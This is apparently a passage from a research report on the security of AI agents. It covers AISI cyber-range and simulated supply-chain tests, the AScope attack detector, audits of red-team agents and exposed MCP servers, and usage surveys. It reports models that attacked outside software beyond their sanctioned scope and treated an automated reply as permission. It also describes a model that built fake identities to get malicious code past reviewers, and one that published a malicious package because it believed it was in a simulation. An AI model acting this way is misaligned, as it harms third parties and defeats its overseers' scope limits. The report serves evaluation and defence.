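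GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). A typical successful run by the newest model took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

The agents attacked only what AISI had asked them to attack, so the tests measured ability, not inclination. Ability still matters for containment, because a model that tries to break out in 1% of runs and always succeeds will do more damage than one that tries in half of them and always fails. OpenAI's tests suggest that newer models try some kinds of shortcut less often, while AISI's suggest that they are much better at breaking into networks when they do try.

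Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company's network because nobody was watching for intruders, AISI had turned off some of Windows' protections, and the model's own safeguards were disabled. A mistake in the simulated router also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to block at the start. In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, too, the test network differed slightly from what the testers thought they had built.

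### Simulated attacks on outside software

After the July incident, AISI designed a test, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), to see whether other models would attack outside software in the same way. Software generated a wide range of scenarios, each with a hacking challenge and a target that the agent had permission to attack. A modified version of Petri, a tool for testing models, then simulated the agent's surroundings, so nothing the agent did could reach a real system. The simulation included an internet full of people and projects that the agent had no permission to attack.

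A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people rely on, so the malicious code reaches them through a source they trust. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian report on the test, describes the agent's steps. After reading a summary of earlier failed attempts at the challenge, the agent chose a piece of outside software and wrote malicious code for it. It then created false identities, which often required providing an email address and solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. It built trust with harmless contributions and posted supportive comments under other names until a simulated reviewer accepted the code.

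GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). AISI then narrowed the objective by instructing the agent to stay within a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. This result counts against Anthropic's suggestion in July that its own models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had defined the scope.

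Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This exposes a weakness in confirmation policies like the one in OpenAI's office test, which protect the company only if someone who can refuse is there to answer.

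AISI's results reverse OpenAI's ranking of the models. In OpenAI's hidden-flag test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in more than half of the runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, but in AISI's test Astra completed an attack more than four times as often as Sol. Three differences between the tests may explain this. First, AISI used ten scenarios that had most often drawn out-of-scope behaviour from GPT-6, which would inflate the rates and could exaggerate the gap between Astra and older models. Second, AISI counted completed attacks, and a more capable model is more likely to finish a long one. Third, OpenAI's hidden flags were in the test's own software, whereas AISI's targets were outside projects, so training that discouraged the first kind of shortcut may not have covered the second.

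Neither result is enough to judge which model is safer overall. A company that wanted to use Astra would have to ask which test more closely resembles its own setting. If its agent can contact outsiders, AISI's test is the closer match.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, because a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. Claude Opus 4 was less likely to resort to blackmail when it thought it was in a test, but Mythos 5 used the belief that it was in a simulation to justify publishing a malicious package on the real internet.

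*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) extended the simulations to more models. Most of them took some unsanctioned actions, and Mythos 5 did so most often. The paper also recorded why models stopped before completing an attack. Some reasoned that it would be harmful or out of scope, while others cited practical obstacles. Attack rates don't distinguish between these reasons, but a model that stopped because of an obstacle might go ahead once it became more capable or got better tools. The paper treats the reasons as indicative only, because transcripts often mixed several and some were hard to interpret.

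### Detecting an attack from several layers

The experiments so far test what causes or prevents harm. Cai and colleagues built a detector called AScope to test whether a defender catches more by analysing the layers of the combined attack surface together. It matches records of what agents said and which tools they called with the operating system's records of programs, files and network connections. It then links the events into a graph, picks out suspicious chains, and has a language model check each chain against three rules: the actions should fit the user's task, sensitive data should not go to untrusted destinations, and nothing should gain privileges without authorisation.

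In one example, an outside email contains a malicious instruction. A planning agent reads it and asks a second agent to look up employees' addresses in a staff database. A third agent then sends messages to those employees. The database query and the internal emails each look like ordinary work, and the attack is visible only in the whole chain from the first email to the last.

Cai and colleagues tested AScope on ten attack scenarios that they had built themselves. The scenarios contained 72 malicious nodes, meaning agents, programs, files or connections involved in an attack, and 23 complete attack paths. AScope found 55 of the nodes, with two false alarms, and 13 of the paths, with three false alarms. They summarise these results with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that were correct) with recall R (the share of real cases found):

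F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

AScope was much better at spotting parts of an attack (nodes) than at reconstructing the whole route (paths). Its F1 score was 85.3% for nodes and 66.7% for paths, with a path precision of 13/16 and recall of 13/23. It scored lower on paths partly because it sometimes merged those that met at the same node.

Other detectors did far worse on the nodes. Qwen3Guard, a model that screens text, scored 35.8%, and G-Safeguard, which analyses messages between agents, scored 9.5%. A language model with the same rules as AScope but only the raw, unlinked logs scored 21.9%, so AScope's advantage seems to have come from connecting the events and not simply from collecting more of them.

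This supports the combined approach, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of a second layer. That would require running AScope on the same ten scenarios with only the agents' records, only the operating system's records, and both together. The paper's comparisons instead remove parts of the software, such as the step that builds the graph.

A second experiment comes closer. It compared AScope with AlignmentCheck, an existing detector for agents' records, on 645 recorded runs from AgentDojo. Both used the same language model as a judge. AgentDojo has no operating-system records, so AScope could use only the agents' records. Each detector found 284 of the 288 successful attacks, but AScope raised 81 false alarms among the other 357 runs, compared with 35 for AlignmentCheck. Without operating-system records, AScope often could not distinguish attacks that had worked from attacks the agent had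 only read. Those records might have settled many of these cases, but AgentDojo offers no way to check.

AScope's rule about the user's task has a weakness because it works out what the task permits partly from the agent's own declared plan, along with the user's request. In the invoice example, AScope might have accepted the renewal as part of the job if the agent had included it in that plan.

### Varying all three layers at once

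A full test of the combined attack surface would try every combination of goal, tools and infrastructure. With two settings for each, that makes eight groups of runs. For the invoice company, the settings could be a broad or a narrow instruction, an open payment permission or one tied to purchase orders, and automatic approval or human review.

Let h(g, t, i) be the share of runs that end in an unwanted contract. Each letter is 1 if that layer has the risky setting and 0 if it has the safe one. The three-way interaction is

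I = h(1,1,1) − h(1,1,0) − h(1,0,1) − h(0,1,1) + h(1,0,0) + h(0,1,0) + h(0,0,1) − h(0,0,0)

If harm needs all three faults, the other seven rates are zero and I equals h(1,1,1). If each fault adds the same amount of harm whether or not the other two are present, I is zero, and a company could analyse the layers separately and add up the results.

None of the experiments described here has this design. OpenAI's office test comes closest because it crosses a change in the model's training with a change in an instruction, but both affect the objective. The hundredfold result comes from comparing two bundles of changes. AISI's scope test rewrote the instructions but left the simulated internet open. CaMeL restructures the agent and enforces a policy but keeps the tasks the same.

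Cost is one obstacle. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, researchers need about 300 runs in each group, or 2,400 across all eight. A typical successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price 2,400 runs would cost about $400,000. Invoice tasks should be far cheaper, so a company could run a smaller version of the experiment on its own agent before giving it access to real money.

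## How common the risky combinations are in practice

Incidents and experiments do not show how many deployments combine an open-ended goal, a powerful tool and weak infrastructure. Researchers have studied this question by auditing products, scanning the internet, analysing usage records and surveying organisations, but they have mostly counted products, servers, tool calls or firms rather than deployments.

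### An audit of agents that break into systems

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, June 2026) audited 12 open-source agents that attack computer systems on their owners' behalf, usually to find weaknesses before criminals do. The audit covered the most popular agents of this kind and used seven language models. It kept the default settings but turned on any optional sandbox or guardrail, and it assumed that the owner had changed default passwords, so the results apply to a fairly careful owner.

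The attacker in this audit controlled only the system that each agent was testing, but could still make the agents run harmful code almost every time. The attacker needed no obvious injected instruction because the attack exploited the agent's pursuit of its own goal. The attacker could then reach the owner's machine through 10 of the 12 agents. Three had no sandbox. The other nine ran in containers, a common type of sandbox, and the attacker could escape from seven of them.

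The agents had similar design flaws. Their containers often had more privileges than they needed, sometimes because hacking tools require low-level network access and sometimes for convenience. Some containers held secret keys, shared folders with the software that managed the agent, or could send that software commands without logging in. None of the 12 agents reliably prevented an attacker who had taken control of it from using it against other targets. Where limits existed, the managing software checked commands before they ran, but the operating system did not enforce the limits.

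All three parts of the combined surface are present here: a goal of breaking into systems, a command line and a weak container. But 10 out of 12 is a share of products, not installations, and one popular product could account for most installations. An invoice agent would probably need fewer privileges than a hacking agent. Pasquini and colleagues plausibly argue that a planning error could cause the same damage as an attacker, but they did not measure how often that happens.

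### Tool servers on the open internet

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents, such as a database search or a way to send email. A local server runs on the user's computer, where outsiders can't normally reach it. A remote server is a web service, so anyone on the internet may be able to use its tools if it doesn't require credentials.

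*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) reports a scan of 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems. The researchers sent each address the message that opens an MCP session and found 7,973 live servers, of which 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication.

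The researchers examined a random selection of these open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One server, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The 40.55% is therefore a reasonable measure of missing authentication, but it greatly overstates how many servers expose something valuable.

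Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without sharing the password, and found at least one flaw in each. They had started with 2,428 OAuth servers but tested far fewer, partly because strict corporate controls kept them out of 316. The sample may therefore leave out the best-protected servers, so the result does not show that every OAuth server has a flaw.

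A second scan went beyond authentication. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources in July 2026, including software registries and website certificate records, and confirmed 640 servers. Active tests of 414 of them found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. If each was on a different server, about 16% of the tested servers were vulnerable, but the share is lower if some had several.

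The two scans and an earlier analysis of open-source servers, which *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites, give very different figures for the use of OAuth:

| Source | Date | What it counted | Share using OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Authenticator* | Cited in November 2026 | 5,205 open-source servers | 8.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published in May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | 30.5% |
| Padilla | Scanned in July 2026 | 414 actively tested remote servers | 8.2% |

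The differences may come largely from the samples. Many open-source servers run locally, where OAuth is less useful, and active tests may be easier to run on servers that don't require a login. Some of the 91.8% of Padilla's servers without OAuth may also be protected in other ways. In the scan by Zhou and colleagues, 29% of servers relied on a fixed key or token instead of OAuth.

Remote servers also come and go quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 41.6% were gone about three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers publish servers without a security review, but many of the servers could also have been short-lived tests. Either way, a month of repeated scans will count many servers that were never online at the same time.

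Analyses of code can cover more servers than live tests. Padilla lists one that covered 67,057 registry entries and another that covered 39,884 code repositories. Neither contacted a running server, so they can't show which protections an owner has switched on.

Collections of known flaws are even weaker evidence of frequency, because they don't count the servers without known flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) analyses 24 confirmed vulnerabilities and classifies 14 as critical. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collects 53 vulnerabilities from 45 servers. These collections are still useful for helping developers learn what goes wrong.

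### Exposed credentials

*Agent Authenticator* also cites a 2026 survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in MCP configuration files. Of these, 2,117, or about 9%, were valid. A thief could use any valid secret, so this figure is a closer measure of usable access than a count of missing login pages.

The survey doesn't give the share of agents with exposed credentials, because it covers only files that people had made public, and one developer may have published several keys. A valid key might also give access to anything from a weather service to a payment account. The analysis of 5,205 open-source servers found that 88% need credentials and 53% rely on fixed keys or tokens. Such keys can work for anyone who has them until the owner replaces them, so a leak can cause harm long after the agent has finished its task.

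### What agents do in use

Scans show which tools are available but not how much agents use them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, catalogued 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers, covering November 2024 to February 2026. A language model sorted them into tools for reading data, tools for reasoning about it, and "action" tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending money. Action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65%.

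"Use" here means downloads, which were available for only 3,854 of the servers. A developer who sets up ten new machines may download the same server ten times, while a company that keeps its own copy can use it every day without adding to the count. Stein cautions that the figures might mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The trend towards action tools is good evidence that developers want agents to do more than read, but it doesn't show that 65% of agents' tool calls change something.

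About 45% of downloads were for servers that give access to an open environment, such as a web browser or a whole computer. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions were a fast-growing exception.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule requiring human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions.

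These figures are reassuring, but Anthropic sells access to the models it studied, and Claude classified the calls. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the data by hand. The figures could be too high or too low. Some risky calls may have been tests, and people may have reviewed some calls where Anthropic couldn't see it.

Sampling by call also gives more weight to busy agents. Suppose one coding agent makes 990 calls with a person watching, while ten payment agents make one call each with nobody watching. A person then watches 99% of the calls but only one of the 11 deployments.

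Human involvement also varies by task and user. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems, which works only if they notice a harmful step before it takes effect.

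The figures may already be out of date. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

### Surveys of organisations

An academic survey of 306 practitioners, which Stein summarises, found that 68% of deployers restricted their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a person had to intervene. That is encouraging for long tasks, but it doesn't limit an agent's permissions, and the invoice agent could renew the subscription in one step.

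Much of the other survey evidence comes from companies that sell security products. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), published in July, draws on investigations and monitoring data from a customer base of more than 625,000 organisations. It is sometimes treated as a source of survey figures, but it has no survey question to assess because it isn't a survey. Sophos also sells the monitoring and response services that the report's findings make attractive.

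The report also repeats other vendors' figures. One, from the identity-management company Saviynt and Cybersecurity Insiders, is that 71% of large enterprises have agents with access to core business systems but only 16% govern that access effectively. Sophos doesn't give the wording of the question, and it is unclear whether the 16% refers to all the enterprises or only to those with agents. If it refers to all of them, and every firm that governs access well has agents, then about 23% of firms with such agents govern them effectively:

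16 ÷ 71 ≈ 23%

BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling access, reported a 466.7% increase in active agents at companies over a year. Sophos and Palmer (2026), in *AI Agents Now the Enterprises Fastest Growing Exposed Attack Surface*, repeated the figure, but neither gives the starting number. Without it, the increase could be from 3 agents to 17 or from 3,000 to 17,000.

Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), another vendor's report, found that 92% of security professionals were concerned about the impact of AI agents. This figure doesn't measure exposure, because people may worry about agents that their own company has never used.

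Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026), a different report from May, does include its survey questions. In the survey, which Sophos commissioned, 5,000 IT and security leaders in 17 countries were asked, "Has your organization experienced any identity-related security breaches in the past 12 months?" and 70.9% reported at least one. Sophos also sells products that detect identity attacks.

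The survey groups AI agents with service accounts, access keys and connected devices under "non-human identities", so a breach through an old backup account would count the same as one through an agent. A headline in Security Management nonetheless linked the results to AI agents.

Sophos's claim that weak management of non-human identities contributed to 41% of identity breaches also comes from a small part of its survey, because only the 510 organisations that had failed to stop their most serious attack answered the question about causes. About 207 of them gave this cause, or about 4% of the 5,000 organisations surveyed. The share with this weakness could be higher, because organisations that stopped their worst attack may have had it too.

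### Why a share of firms is not a rate per agent

Even a survey that asked only about agents would have a problem with its denominator. Suppose that 70.9% of firms reported at least one agent incident in a year, borrowing the figure from Sophos purely for illustration. If every firm had n agents, and each agent independently had a chance p of an incident that year, the share of firms with an incident would be

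F = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The same survey result would then fit very different levels of risk:

| Agents per firm | Yearly chance of an incident for each agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.9% |
| 10 | 11.6% |
| 100 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.12% |

A firm with safer agents can be more likely to report an incident because it runs more of them. A firm with 100 agents that each have a 1% chance of trouble has about a 63% chance of at least one incident, compared with 30% for a firm whose only agent has a 30% chance of trouble. A survey that asks firms whether they have had any incident would therefore make the firm with safer agents look worse.

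Surveying firms about how many incidents they had would help only if they also reported how many agents they ran and for how long, because an agent that works all year has more opportunities to fail than one a team tries out for an afternoon.

### The missing base rate

The number that a company would most like to know is the share of comparable deployments that combine an open-ended goal, powerful tools and weak infrastructure. Separate figures for the three can't supply it. If G, T and I are the shares of deployments with each fault, the share with all three lies in this range:

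max(0, G + T + I − 2) ≤ share with all three ≤ min(G, T, I)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of deployments have an open-ended goal, 50% have powerful tools and 40% have weak infrastructure. The share with all three could be anywhere from zero to 40%. If the three were independent, it would be 12%, but there is little reason to assume independence. The share could be higher because a team in a hurry may write a vague instruction, grant broad access and skip the sandbox, or lower because a bank might allow powerful tools only on its best-protected systems.

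One requirement can produce two of the faults. The offensive-security agents need powerful hacking tools for their work, and those tools often need container privileges that weaken the sandbox.

Anthropic's figures also don't show how often the risks occur together. About 20% of the calls came from agents with no apparent safeguard and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, so the share with both problems could be anywhere from zero to 0.8%, or up to about 8,000 calls in a sample of nearly a million.

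Risky combinations are hard to count partly because each observer sees only some of the layers. An internet scan can test a server but can't show what goal an agent will have when using it. A model provider can read many of the instructions and tool calls but may know little about the customer's network. The company that runs the agent is in the best position to see its goal, tools and infrastructure together, if it knows the agent exists.

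A company could estimate what share of its own deployments have all three faults by recording the instructions, permissions and infrastructure of a random sample. The sample would have to be fairly large. If the company checked 100 deployments out of thousands and found none with all three, the true share could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

The sample would also miss any agent that isn't in the company's inventory. In a Saviynt survey cited by Sophos, 75% of respondents had found staff using AI tools without approval, though that figure comes from a vendor and covers all AI tools, not just agents. Nobody is likely to have reviewed an unregistered agent's permissions, so leaving these agents out would probably make the company's estimate too low.
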